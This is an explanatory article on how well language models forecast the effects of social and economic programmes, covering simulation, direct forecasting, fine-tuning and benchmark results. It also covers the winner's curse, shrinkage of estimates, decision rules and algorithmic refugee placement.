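An employment service may want to offer something nobody has tried on its jobseekers, such as counselling by chatbot. It has no trial or records to estimate the effect from, and perhaps no similar published study. A language model can still forecast the effect within minutes, and researchers have compared such forecasts with the results of more than a hundred experiments.

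### Three ways to make a forecast

One method, simulation, copies the structure of an experiment. Researchers give the model a profile of a person (say, a 42-year-old woman with a degree who has been out of work for five months), describe what happened to her, and ask how she would answer a survey question. They do this for hundreds of profiles, with the action and without it, and subtract:

predicted effect = average simulated answer with the action − average simulated answer without it.

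If 500 simulated jobseekers average 6.5 for life satisfaction with counselling and 6.1 without it, the predicted effect is 0.4 points. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes a more detailed version, in which researchers build a "digital twin" of a particular person from their past survey answers and interviews. (These twins are unrelated to the statistical ones that Chetty and colleagues found in tax records.) *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026) reports that a new study found digital twins don't yet reproduce the views of the people they are modelled on. A forecast of an average effect can still be accurate, because errors about individuals can cancel out, but only if the errors are about the same with the action as without it.

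Researchers can also ask the model for the effect directly, without simulating people. They describe the programme, the participants and the outcome, and request a best guess along with quantiles. If the 10th percentile is −0.1 points and the 90th is 0.5, the model puts an 80% chance on a result between them. In an early test, Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 and its predecessor, GPT-3.5, to predict the findings of one large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions (*Can large language models help predict results*). The correlation with the measured effects was 0.89 for GPT-4's forecasts, 0.87 for the pooled forecasts of 119 experts, and 0.07 for GPT-3.5's forecasts.

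The remaining method is to train a model further on the results of past experiments, which is called fine-tuning. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, built a dataset for this called SocSci210. It holds 2.9 million answers that 400,491 people gave in 210 American experiments. Each training example consists of a person's profile, the text they saw, the question and their real answer r. Training reduces

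loss = −log P(r | profile, text, question),

where P is the probability that the model gives to the real answer. If a woman answered 6 on a seven-point scale and the model had given that answer a 10% chance, the loss is 2.3. Raising the chance to 30% lowers the loss to 1.2. Researchers then use the fine-tuned model for simulation in the usual way.

Simulation and direct questions may suit different models. The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior* reports on a dataset of about 26 million answers from psychology experiments. Models trained only to predict text gave more probability to people's real answers than the chatbots built from them did, and the gap was largest for chatbots trained to reason step by step. This makes sense, because people don't reason step by step through most surveys. Reasoning may well help a model that is asked directly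 for an effect, since that task is closer to an economist's than to a participant's.

### Simulating 70 American experiments

The best-known test of simulation is *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments*, which Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues published in Nature in 2026. They collected 70 preregistered survey experiments on nationally representative American samples, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. In a survey experiment, people typically read a message or a scenario and then answer questions about it. The researchers gave GPT-4 the materials and profiles of imaginary participants, including their age, education, ethnicity and party, and compared its simulated answers across conditions.

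The predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones, and were about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of people. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, an earlier version of the work by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reported a correlation of 0.85 in a slightly different archive of 476 effects and 105,165 participants. The correlation was 0.90 for studies that were unpublished and so couldn't have been in the training data, which means memorization alone doesn't explain GPT-4's accuracy.

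Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, notes that GPT-4 made effects look about twice as large as they were. Human forecasters overestimate too, according to the German newspaper taz, in *Kann KI das Verhalten von Menschen vorhersagen?*. *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?* (2024) reran 156 psychology experiments on three models and reproduced 73% to 81% of the main effects, but at two to three times their original size on a standard scale. The models reproduced only 46% to 63% of interactions, in which one factor changes the effect of another. Such simulations may therefore mislead an agency that wants to know who would gain most from a course, since a difference in effect between groups is an interaction.

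GPT-4's correlations were also lower on a second archive, which contains 15 megastudies with 606 effects, though they were still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts. A megastudy tests many treatments on the same outcome, such as 25 ways of making American partisans less hostile to one another. The correlations may be lower partly because the treatments in a megastudy resemble each other and have similar effects, which makes them hard to rank. An agency choosing between four versions of a reminder letter has the same difficulty.

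Bickley reports that combining the model's predictions with people's gave better forecasts than either alone, and that accuracy was somewhat higher for white and Republican participants. Such forecasts can also be used to do harm. A chatbot that refuses to write a post against vaccination could still help someone pick the existing posts most likely to put readers off a Covid vaccine.

### How to score a forecast of an effect

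Correlation is a poor measure of forecasts used to decide whether a programme is worth its cost, because doubling every forecast leaves the correlation unchanged. Suppose a programme costs £1,000 per person and would raise life satisfaction by 0.05 points for a year, worth about £800 at the British price of a WELLBY. If the forecast is 0.10 points, the gain appears to be worth about £1,600, and an agency relying on the forecast would fund a programme it should turn down.

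Squared error catches this mistake. If the true effect is τ and the forecast is 2τ, the squared error is

(2τ − τ)² = τ²,

which is exactly the squared error of a forecast of zero. So a model that ranked every programme perfectly but doubled every effect would do no better, by this measure, than someone who always said that nothing works. Halving its forecasts would make them perfect, but the agency can only know to halve them if somebody has compared earlier forecasts with real results. The right correction may also differ between survey experiments and year-long courses.

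A mean squared error (MSE) means little by itself, since it depends on how large the effects are. A skill score compares it with the error of a simple benchmark:

skill = 1 − (model's MSE ÷ benchmark's MSE).

A perfect forecaster scores 100%, one that only equals the benchmark scores 0%, and a worse one scores below zero.

### Forecasting trials before their results appear

The strongest evidence so far comes from *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026). Economists often register a trial in advance, describing what they will do and measure. Vivalt asked six models to forecast the effects from these descriptions, then compared the forecasts with results that came out after the models' knowledge cut-offs.

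Claude Opus 5 wrote the forecasting questions and GPT-6 Astra checked them, using only the registrations. They produced 14,103 questions about 39 papers. Most had no single matching number in the finished paper, or none that Vivalt could convert into standard deviations. Further screening left 1,459 questions from 36 papers. The subjects include school phone bans, AI tutoring, support for jobseekers and the French trial in which people discussed personal matters with AI every day. The models had no web access.

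GPT-6 Astra has the latest cut-off, at the end of April 2026, so only results released from May onwards count for it. That leaves 862 questions from 21 papers. All six models answered them, and every paper has equal weight:

| Forecaster | MSE (in squared SDs) | Skill against "no effect" | Skill against the average of other papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0213 | 47% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0226 | 44% | 35% |
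| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.0226 | 44% | 35% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0233 | 42% | 33% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0235 | 41% | 32% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.0299 | 25% | 14% |
| Average of other papers | 0.0348 | 13% | 0% |
| Always zero | 0.0400 | 0% | −15% |

All six models beat both benchmarks. The gaps among the top five are small, and Vivalt cautions that differences between models aren't always statistically significant. Three papers supplied 611 of the 862 questions, so the results depend somewhat on how the questions are weighted. If every question counts equally, GPT-6 Astra's skill is about 36% against either benchmark.

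The models also exaggerated much less than GPT-4 had in the simulations. When GPT-6 Astra forecast an effect 0.10 SD larger, the measured effect was 0.086 SD larger on average. It isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from newer models and how much from asking for the effect directly, because nobody has tried both methods with the same models on the same trials.

GPT-6 Astra's median error was 0.053 SD. For life satisfaction, with an SD of 2 points, that is about 0.1 points, as large as the whole effect of counselling in the hypothetical employment service. Some of the error comes from the trials, because measured effects are partly due to chance. Vivalt could subtract that part for 538 questions, which left an MSE of 0.0145 and raised the skill scores to 62% and 55%.

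This adjusted figure allows a rough comparison between a forecast and a trial. A simple trial with n people in each arm has a squared standard error of 2/n in squared SDs, which equals 0.0145 when n is about 138. By this measure, a forecast is about as accurate as a trial with 140 people in each arm. That is impressive for something that takes minutes, but a trial of that size is small, and detecting an effect of 0.1 points takes about 6,300 people per arm. Much of the average error comes from a few papers with very inaccurate forecasts, so most forecasts are more accurate than the average suggests.

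#### Whether the models know when they are unsure

An agency could tolerate occasional bad forecasts if it knew which ones to distrust. Vivalt asked six models for the 10th and 90th percentiles, a range that should contain 80% of the measured effects. For five of the models, the ranges contained between 74.7% and 82.9%, close enough to 80% that chance could explain the difference. GPT-5.1 was overconfident, and its ranges contained only 65.3%. Forecasts with wider ranges also tended to have larger errors, so the width can help identify which forecasts are likely to be wrong.

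These intervals are for a trial's reported result, which includes chance error. An agency that cares about the true effect needs a somewhat narrower interval. Suppose a model's interval for a trial runs from −0.10 to 0.30 SD. If the forecast is normally distributed, its standard deviation is about 0.156. If the trial's standard error will be 0.10, the standard deviation for the true effect is √(0.156² − 0.10²), or about 0.12, and the interval narrows to about −0.05 to 0.25.

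#### Whether the results had leaked

A forecast doesn't test a model's ability to predict if the result was in its training data. Using only papers released after the training cut-off doesn't rule this out, because papers circulate in seminars and drafts long before their official release. Vivalt therefore searched for earlier disclosures in conference abstracts, slides, authors' web pages and the news, and excluded the whole paper if any of its results had appeared. The models also had to flag any result they recalled. They flagged none in the 39 remaining papers but some in papers Vivalt had already excluded, which suggests that the check works.

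Vivalt then removed the papers each model had forecast most accurately, on the worst-case assumption that those were the leaked ones. Even with about half of the papers removed, every model still beat the average of the other papers. Some registrations contained pilot results, which are legitimate information but make forecasting easier. Without those papers, GPT-6 Astra's MSE was 0.023, against 0.038 for the average of other papers, so its skill was again about 39%. Vivalt can't fully rule out that researchers revised registrations after seeing their results, but leakage large enough to overturn the findings looks unlikely.

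#### What the benchmarks leave open

The selection of trials is a bigger concern. Vivalt chose trials with detailed registrations, and the models tended to do better when the registrations were longer. Trials that researchers can describe precisely may be the easiest to forecast. A caseworker's two-line description of a new scheme would probably lead to a worse forecast, so an agency could get better forecasts by describing its plans in as much detail as a researcher would.

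Both benchmarks are also weak. "The average of other papers" is an average over unrelated trials, so beating it shows only that the models know more than someone who ignores what the programme is. An official could average earlier trials of the same kind of programme instead. Vivalt did this with the earlier collection of development studies, predicting each study from the others of its type. After rescaling to allow for larger effects in the older studies, the MSE was 0.035. GPT-6 Astra's MSE of 0.021 is lower, but the p-value for the difference is 0.116, and the two figures come from different programmes. The models may well beat a careful reading of the literature, but this comparison doesn't establish that they do. Human experts also did not forecast the same questions.

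### Realistic answers and wrong effects

Agencies will often be unable to check forecasts against trials, since the lack of a trial is why they wanted a forecast. It is tempting to check something easier, namely whether the simulated people answer as real people do. A small invented example shows the danger. Suppose real jobseekers average 6.0 for life satisfaction without counselling and 6.1 with it:

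| | Without counselling | With counselling | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 6.0 | 6.1 | 0.1 |
| Simulation A | 7.0 | 7.1 | 0.1 |
| Simulation B | 6.0 | 6.3 | 0.3 |

Simulation A predicts values that are all one point too high, but it gets the effect exactly right. Although Simulation B looks far more realistic, it predicts an effect three times the true size.

Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, tested how often this happens. They used an experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries got one of 11 messages or exercises about climate change, or none. The outcomes were belief in climate change, support for climate policies, and a task in which participants could do tedious work to have up to eight trees planted. Li and Ji simulated every participant with GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku, which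 are small, cheap models, much less capable than the ones in Vivalt's study.

On realism, the models nearly matched two ordinary statistical models, linear regression and a variant called LASSO, with an average error on a person's answers 1.07 times as large. Their average error on effects was 2.10 times as large, about 9 points on a 100-point scale compared with 4.4.

The factor of two overstates the models' weakness. Li and Ji fitted a separate regression to each group in the experiment, which required data from people who had already received the messages. No such data exist for an untested action. Each country also had only about 80 people per group. If answers have an SD of 25 points, chance alone would put a measured effect about 3 points from the true one on average, so even a perfect forecaster would appear to make errors of that size.

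Li and Ji's attempt to improve the simulations is more persuasive, because it compares the same language models under different prompts. They tried several prompts on people from the control group and looked for the one that gave the most realistic answers, which is how an agency without a trial would have to choose. The most realistic answers came from showing the model how six similar people had answered, but this prompt made the forecasts of effects worse in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. For Claude 3 Haiku, the error on tree planting rose from 8.4 points to 44.2. Another prompt, which asked the model to reason from a psychological theory about values and norms, improved the forecasts of effects in eight of nine cases, but an agency choosing by realism alone would not reliably have picked it.

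One problem was that the simulated people were too consistent. Belief in climate change correlated with doing the tree-planting work at only 0.11 among real participants, but at 0.39 among those simulated by GPT-4o-mini. The theory-based prompt raised the simulated correlation to 0.75. When Li and Ji rewrote messages to argue the opposite case, simulated attitudes generally shifted to match, but simulated behaviour changed in no consistent way. An employment service that simulates jobseekers is likely to face a similar problem. A simulated jobseeker who is persuaded that a course is valuable may finish it, whereas fewer than half of the young Rwandans offered training completed the technical module.

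Li and Ji studied only climate messages and didn't test fine-tuned models, so their numbers may not apply elsewhere. But their warning applies to the SocSci210 results, because Kolluri and colleagues scored their models on realism.

The researchers trained on 170 of the experiments and tested on the other 40, measuring how far the model's distribution of answers was from the real one on a scale from 0 to 1. Fine-tuning improved the score of their best model, built on Qwen2.5-14B, from 0.205 to 0.151, a 26% improvement (the published abstract gives 36%). GPT-4o scored 0.174. Spreading answers evenly over the answer scale would have scored 0.203, so the model was no better than that before fine-tuning. The researchers put the best achievable score at about 0.125 because of random variation in who took part.

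Accuracy on individuals fell at the same time, from 72.9% to 69.5%. A model can get better at simulating a population while getting worse at guessing any one person's answer. If a third of people answer 3, a third 4 and a third 5, a model that always predicts 4 is off by 0.67 on average. A model that reproduces the real spread, without knowing who gives which answer, is off by 0.89.

The largest gain came when a smaller model was trained on some conditions of an experiment and tested on the rest. The distance between its predictions and the real answers fell by 71%. But the model had already seen many people answer the same question, so it could have learned how they usually answer without learning what the new condition changes. Only a comparison of predicted and measured effects would show whether it can predict that change.

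Researchers could fine-tune a model on the effects themselves, but data on effects is scarce. SocSci210 has 2.9 million answers but only 1,194 conditions, and many of the effects are small and noisy. A library of registered trials, including those that failed, would ease this shortage and help forecasters of every kind.

### Using forecasts inside an experiment

It is safest to run the trial anyway and use the forecast to make its estimates more precise. Van Loon and Kanopka (2026) developed estimators for this in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*. They consider simulated people an unreliable replacement for real ones, so they use a language model's predictions as an extra measurement in a randomised experiment.

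The basic idea works as follows. Before the trial, a model predicts each participant's outcome with the action, f₁(x), and without it, f₀(x), from their features x. Chance then decides who gets the action, and researchers record the real outcomes Y. The estimate is

effect = average of f₁(x) − f₀(x) over everyone
+ average of Y − f₁(x) over the treated
− average of Y − f₀(x) over the untreated.

Suppose the model predicts that counselling will raise life satisfaction by 0.40 points. In the trial, treated people score an average of 0.25 points below what the model predicted for them, and untreated people score 0.05 below. The corrected estimate is 0.40 − 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.20, half the effect the model predicted. This correction is right on average however bad the model is, provided researchers fix the predictions in advance, because randomisation makes both groups a fair sample for measuring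 the model's errors.

Good predictions make the estimate more precise because they account for some of the differences between people. If one group happens to include more chronically ill people, the model will have predicted lower scores for them, so subtracting the predictions from the outcomes removes much of the imbalance. If predictions and outcomes have a correlation of r, a well-tuned estimator reduces the variance by a fraction of about r², just as adjusting for an earlier survey answer does. A correlation of 0.3 would reduce the number of people needed in each group from 6,300 to about 5,700.

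But poor predictions can add noise. Researchers can guard against this by multiplying the predictions by a factor between 0 and 1, chosen on separate data. If the factor is zero, the predictions have no effect and the analysis is the same as in an ordinary trial. Fine-tuning the model on data from a small pilot can also improve its predictions. When Kolluri and colleagues fine-tuned a model on data from a tenth of the participants in an experiment, its accuracy on the others rose from 71% to 75%.

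The saving is modest, and an agency that asked people about their life satisfaction before the trial may gain little more from a language model, because those answers alone could cut the number of people needed to about 4,000. The model is worth using only if it improves the predictions further, for example by using caseworkers' notes that a regression can't process.

Averaging a forecast with a trial's result gives a bigger gain at a higher risk. Suppose a trial with 200 people in each arm has a standard error of 0.10 SD, and a forecast has a typical error of 0.12 SD. If their errors are independent, the best average puts 59% of the weight on the trial and has a typical error of about 0.077 SD. A trial result of 0.15 and a forecast of 0.05 would combine to 0.11. But averaging leaves part of the model's error in the estimate. If the model overrates counselling in general, its forecasts will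 bias the estimate upward in every town that uses them.

Forecasts can also help decide which trials to run. An agency with 20 drafts of a letter and money to test five could use a model to drop the least promising. Vivalt suggests concentrating research where a model's interval is wide and a result could change the decision. The drafts with the highest forecasts will tend to do worse than predicted, as happens whenever options are chosen on estimates, but a trial would show this before the agency sent the letter to everyone.

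### What nobody has tested

The evidence covers effects that researchers planned to measure and then measured, mostly in trials. An AI system that acts on its forecasts would also need to predict effects that researchers did not plan to measure.

The clearest gap in the evidence is how well models forecast long-run welfare. Vivalt pools all kinds of outcomes, so the averages don't show how accurate models are on wellbeing in particular, let alone wellbeing ten years later. Researchers could test this without waiting a decade, because new follow-ups of old trials appear every year. A model could forecast the results of the next follow-up from the trial's early results, and researchers could compare its accuracy with that of a surrogate index.

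Spillovers are harder to forecast, because even a model that predicts trial results perfectly will miss any effects the trials miss. For the French job-search programme, such a model would have correctly predicted that participants would do better than other jobseekers in the same labour market, but not that hardly any of this advantage was a gain over having no programme. Models could instead forecast experiments that randomise whole towns, but there are far fewer of those to train models on or score them against.

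Forecasts of an unprecedented action's effects can't be scored until somebody tries the action. The closest substitute is to group past trials by how much similar research existed beforehand and check whether accuracy is lower where there was less. If it is much lower, a good average score on familiar programmes is weak evidence that forecasts for a new one will be accurate. The forecast intervals might widen to reflect this, but Vivalt's results don't show whether they would for a programme unlike anything in the literature.

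The least studied case is a system that forecasts the effects of its own actions. In Vivalt's study, people designed the programmes and the models only predicted the results. When one model does both, the same misconception can spoil both the plan and the forecast. A chatbot that wrongly believes lonely people benefit from long talks about their worries will suggest such talks and predict that they will help. Asking a different model for the forecast may reduce the problem, though models trained on much the same text probably share many misconceptions. Developers could test the system better by recording its forecast before each new kind of action, randomising who receives the action, and keeping a running skill score for that system alone. They would have to restart the score whenever they replaced the model.

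## Choosing among actions by their estimated effects

Once a system has an estimate for every action, it can take the action with the highest estimate. That is often the right choice, but the chosen action will tend to do less good than estimated, even if every estimate is right on average. Statisticians call this the winner's curse.

### Why the best-looking option disappoints

An estimate can be high because a programme works well or because chance pushed the estimate up, and picking the highest of many estimates selects for both. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) calculates how far the chosen option is likely to fall short of its estimate. In one of its examples, reproduced in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019), three options each have a true value of zero, and the errors in their estimates follow a bell curve. The highest estimate is on average 0.85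 standard errors above zero. With ten options, the average rises to 1.54.

The winner's estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the truly best option, and the winner's true value is no higher than that option's. The winner's overestimate is therefore at least as large as the error in the estimate for the truly best option. That error averages zero, so the winner's overestimate averages zero or more.

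Suppose an agency evaluates 100 programmes that have no effect, and each estimate has a standard error of 0.10 SD. The highest of 100 draws from a bell curve averages about 2.5 standard errors above the mean, so the programme with the highest estimate will appear to raise life satisfaction by about 0.25 SD. If the SD is 2 points, that is half a point, or most of the 0.7-point drop associated with losing a job.

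The expected disappointment shrinks slowly as the options' true values move further apart. If three options have true values one standard error apart, an agency picks the best one 73% of the time, but the true value of its choice still falls short of the estimate by 0.54 standard errors on average. The original paper gave this figure as 0.22, which Smith and Winkler corrected in 2007.

### Shrinking the estimates

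Real programmes aren't all useless, so suppose the true effects of the 100 programmes average zero and have an SD of 0.05. The estimates then have an SD of √(0.05² + 0.10²) = 0.112, because they contain both the true differences and the errors. The highest estimate is, on average, 2.5 × 0.112 = 0.28.

To predict the true effect behind it, take the slope of a regression of true effects on estimates. A slope is a covariance divided by a variance. Each estimate is the true effect plus an unrelated error, so its covariance with the true effect is just the variance of true effects, ω². Its own variance is ω² + s², where s is the standard error. The slope, called the shrinkage factor, is

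B = ω² / (ω² + s²) = 0.0025 / (0.0025 + 0.01) = 0.2.

The programme with the top estimate therefore has a true effect of 0.2 × 0.28 = 0.056 on average. If true effects average m instead of zero, the predicted effect is m + B × (estimate − m).

The agency should still choose that programme, since a programme picked at random would have no effect on average. But it should expect an effect of 0.056 SD, a fifth of the estimate.

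Shrinkage changes the ranking only when some estimates are more precise than others. Suppose a small trial estimates one programme's effect at 0.30 with a standard error of 0.15, and a large trial estimates another's at 0.12 with a standard error of 0.03. With ω still at 0.05, the first estimate shrinks to 0.03 and the second to 0.09, so the second programme is the better choice.

Ben-Haim objects that this remedy requires knowing how true effects vary. An organisation that runs many experiments can estimate the variance of true effects from past ones by subtracting the average squared standard error from the variance of the estimates. In the example, 0.0125 − 0.01 recovers the true variance of 0.0025. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, describe a more elaborate version for Meta's experiments. They worry that a single factor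 shrinks estimates too much when a few changes have very large true effects, so their method shrinks large estimates proportionally less. With the numbers above, it would cut an estimate of 1.0 SD only to 0.96, where the simple factor gives 0.20. But it would cut an estimate of 0.28 SD only to 0.19, more than three times the correct value if true effects follow a bell curve.

### When a few errors are enormous

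Heavy-tailed *errors* call for the opposite correction. Real evaluations sometimes contain blunders, such as duplicated records or earnings recorded in the wrong currency, which can make very large errors more common than they would be under a bell curve. Suppose one evaluation in 100 has a blunder that raises its standard error from 0.10 to 1 SD, and nobody knows which one.

| Estimated effect (SD) | Expected true effect, no blunders | Expected true effect, 1% blunders |
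|---|---|---|
| 0.28 | 0.056 | 0.055 |
| 0.50 | 0.100 | 0.006 |
| 1.00 | 0.200 | 0.002 |

A moderately high estimate still suggests a larger true effect, but a very high one is probably a blunder. Comparing more programmes then makes the choice worse. With 100 programmes, the highest estimate is a blunder about a third of the time, so the programme chosen has an expected true effect of about 0.04. With 1,000 programmes, the highest estimate is nearly always a blunder, and the expected true effect drops below 0.01.

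Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version. Let V be an option's true value and X an independent error, and keep only options whose estimate, X + V, is at least t. If X has heavy tails and the tails of V are sufficiently lighter, then as t rises,

E[V | X + V ≥ t] → E[V].

When the errors in the estimates have heavier tails than the true values, extremely strict selection does no better than choosing at random. If the errors have light enough tails, as in a bell curve, and true values have no upper limit, stricter selection keeps finding better options. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* explains the difference intuitively. Under a bell curve, a very high estimate most likely combines a fairly good option with a fairly large error in its favor. Under heavy tails, it comes almost entirely from either the true value or the error, whichever has the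 heavier tail.

Both results assume that errors are independent of true values. According to the post, this assumption is doubtful because ambitious plans tend to have larger effects and to be harder to evaluate. Without independence, the option with the highest estimate can be worse than one chosen at random.

### Learning a decision rule

In the employment service example, a rule that gave training to recent workers and cash to the rest did more good than any single programme. In 2018, the economists Kitagawa and Tetenov proposed a way to find such rules, called empirical welfare maximisation. It takes data from a trial and picks, from a set of permitted rules, the rule with the highest estimated welfare. One way to score a rule π is

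V̂(π) = (1/N) Σ Yᵢ / e(Tᵢ, xᵢ), adding up only people for whom Tᵢ = π(xᵢ).

Here Tᵢ is the action person i got in the trial, e(Tᵢ, xᵢ) is their chance of getting it, and Yᵢ is their outcome. If the trial gave each of three programmes to a third of people at random, the score uses only those who got what the rule would have given them, and counts each of them three times. Athey and Wager (2021) extended the approach to observational data, using doubly robust scores.

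The set of permitted rules has to be small, because a rule that could treat every combination of features differently would mostly fit noise in the data. Researchers often allow only short decision trees that split people on two or three features.

Ida, Ishihara and colleagues (2021), in *Paternalism, Autonomy, or Both?*, used such trees on a trial of electricity rebates with 3,870 Japanese households. They measured welfare as the programme's social benefit minus its cost per household. When the rule could only include or exclude a household, it included 52%. When it could also let households decide for themselves, it included 37%, excluded 19% and gave the other 44% the choice, which raised estimated welfare further. In the last group, the programme raised welfare among households that would opt in and lowered it among those that wouldn't, so their choices provided information that the recorded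 features lacked.

The winning rule is chosen because it has the highest score of many, so its score is inflated, a bias called the winner's curse. The standard precaution is to learn the rule on one part of the trial data and score it once on the rest. Even that score is based on how people behaved before the rule existed, and they may behave differently afterwards.

### The case of refugee placement

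Governments and resettlement agencies decide where many refugees first live, which affects their chances of finding work. In 2018, Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues proposed training a model to predict each refugee's chance of employment in each location. An optimiser then assigns people to locations to maximise total predicted employment without exceeding any location's capacity. Ahani and colleagues published a similar system in 2021. Across the two papers, the estimated increases in refugee employment from better placement ranged from 22% to 75%.

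Both teams got these figures by using a predictive model to estimate how many people would have found work under the new placements. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, tested this method, called model-based evaluation, in a simulation where new placements couldn't change expected total employment. Each simulated refugee's chance of employment was the average of a personal score and a location score, so no location suited one kind of refugee better than another. Every location was also full, so moving one person in meant moving another out.

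The researchers trained models on 33,000 simulated refugees and used the optimiser to place another 1,000 among 43 locations. The gains estimated by model-based evaluation were around 60%. The bias was largest for the type of model used in the 2018 paper, though Bastani and colleagues warn that other types did worse under other settings.

#### Why the usual safeguards failed

The models predicted well on new data, and past placements had been random, but this wasn't enough. An example adapted from one of the researchers' theoretical examples, with invented numbers, shows why. In either of two towns, English speakers have a 50% chance of finding work and other refugees have a 30% chance. In the past, a lottery sent 1% of people to town A and 99% to town B.

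The records show that English speakers do better. But they include so few people from town A that they give little evidence of whether English helps in both towns or only in B. Most machine-learning models use regularisation, which penalises large effects to avoid fitting noise. Here the penalty makes the model attribute half of the advantage to an effect of English in both towns and half to an extra effect in B alone.

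| | True chance, both towns | Predicted, town A | Predicted, town B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English speakers | 50% | 45% | 50% |
| Others | 30% | 35% | 30% |

The predictions are exactly right for town B, where 99% of past refugees went, so the model passes any test of accuracy on past data. The optimiser then sends everyone who doesn't speak English to town A, because the model predicts a five-point gain that doesn't exist. The earlier lottery doesn't prevent this, because it put so few people in A. A second model, trained with the same penalty on separate data that also has too few people in A, makes the same mistake and appears to confirm the gain.

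Suppose a rule π assigns action π(x) to people with features x, and let R(x, a) be the model's prediction minus the true average outcome for those people under action a. The bias in the rule's estimated value is then the average of R(x, π(x)). Ordinary accuracy tests can miss this bias because they average errors over the actions people received in the past, while the optimiser tends to choose actions for which R is positive.

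A model that is too simple fails in the same way, however much data it has. For example, if a course's benefit rises steadily with its length up to 99 days, then falls to nothing at 100, a straight line fitted to randomised data on courses of every length would have a typical error of only about 6% of the peak benefit. But choosing the length with the highest predicted benefit would mean choosing 100 days, where the line predicts almost the full benefit and the actual benefit is zero.

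Bastani and colleagues then looked for this practice in *Management Science*, a leading journal. A keyword search for 2015–2024 returned 875 papers, which GPT-5.2 narrowed to 111 for the researchers to read. Of these, 55 estimated a model from data, optimised a decision with it and reported the improvement. All but two of the 55 used model-based evaluation, and 35 judged the decision with the same model that had chosen it. Nearly half defended their results by citing the model's accuracy. The sample covers only one journal, but its papers support decisions about prices and medical treatment, so the practice isn't limited to refugee placement.

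#### New estimates from old placements

The simulation shows that the method can produce a large estimated gain where there is none. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show the published placement rules were useless. Bansak, Paulson and colleagues (2026) replied in *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices* with new estimates for the United States. These use the outcomes of refugees whom the agency happened to send where the algorithm would have sent them, and give more weight to refugees sent to rarely used locations. The table shows the estimated gain in employment, in percentage points, from a base of about 34%, with 95% confidence intervals.

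| Method | Data and model from 2018 | Newer model, all 2016 placements |
|---|---|---|
| Model-based | 13.2 | 8.4 |
| Weighting only | 14.2 (−0.4 to 28.8) | 4.3 (−7.0 to 15.7) |
| Weighting plus model (doubly robust) | 9.6 (−4.5 to 23.6) | 8.5 (0.0 to 17.0) |

When the researchers repeated the analysis with other assumptions, the weighted estimates ranged from 1.6 to 20.7 points. These estimates were usually significant and not systematically lower than the model-based ones, so the researchers see no evidence of a winner's curse. They suggest that regularisation may have made their models understate the differences between locations.

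This is reasonable evidence that placement helps, but weak evidence about how much it helps. In the original data, the doubly robust interval includes no gain and also a gain well above the model's 13.2 points, so this check could easily have missed a model-based estimate that was twice the true gain.

#### A trial in Switzerland

Better evidence comes from *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial* (Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues, September 2026), which reports on 2,000 refugee cases, each a family or an individual, that entered Switzerland's asylum system from 2020 to 2023. The trial randomized whether placement officers saw the algorithm's recommended canton or one drawn at random under the usual quotas. Neither the officers nor the refugees knew which it was, and the officers followed 97% of recommendations. The two groups had separate but identical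 sets of places, so the algorithm's group couldn't do better simply by getting more places in the best labour markets.

Over three years, adults in the control group worked in 22.3% of months, and those in the algorithm's group worked in 2.2 percentage points more, a gain of about 10%. The confidence interval, 0.05 to 4.33 points, barely excludes zero. The gain was 3.9 points for people placed in 2022 and 2023, but those placed in 2020 and 2021 had no detectable gain. The researchers attribute the difference to Covid, which changed the labour market after the model had been trained on earlier data. They hadn't planned this comparison, though they had noted the risk in their plan.

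The 2018 paper predicted that third-year employment in Switzerland would rise by 11 points, from 15% to 26%, a relative increase of 73%. The trial's closest measure rose by 4.6 points, with an interval from 0.8 to 8.5. The winner's curse may explain some of the shortfall, but the trial also tested a weaker system. That system had to spread nationalities evenly, which ruled out many matches based on language or community, and it placed people as they arrived instead of all at once. For the 2022–2023 cohorts, the model's forecast for the rule as used was 3.0 points, slightly below the 3.9 that the trial measured. The method therefore raised employment, but the 11-point prediction was much too high to budget around.

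### More cautious ways to choose

The most reliable remedy is to evaluate the rule by weighting, on randomised data that was not used to learn it. The estimate is then right on average even if the model is bad, but most of the data goes unused. If 1,000 refugees are randomly assigned to 43 equally likely locations, only about 23 will have gone where the rule would send them, and the confidence interval for their employment rate will extend about 19 percentage points either way. Grouping similar locations produces more matches but makes the rule less specific.

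Shrinkage requires only a collection of comparable past results. *Empirical Bayes Selection for Value Maximization* (2022) finds that choosing by shrunken estimates loses little value even when the individual estimates are imprecise, presumably because most mistakes are choices between options of nearly equal value. But shrinkage corrects only for chance error, so it wouldn't have removed the false gain in town A, which came from a bias that would also appear in more data of the same kind.

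An agency can also rank options by a lower bound, such as the estimate minus 1.64 standard errors. In the earlier pair of trials, the programme with the estimate of 0.30 has a lower bound of 0.05 and the one with 0.12 has a lower bound of 0.07, so the better-studied programme ranks higher again. This method is biased against new programmes, because an untried programme has a wide interval and the agency may never learn that it works. Outliers can also make the bound too high. *Robust Mean Estimation for Optimization* (2025) studies estimators that keep the chance of overestimating small even with heavy-tailed data.

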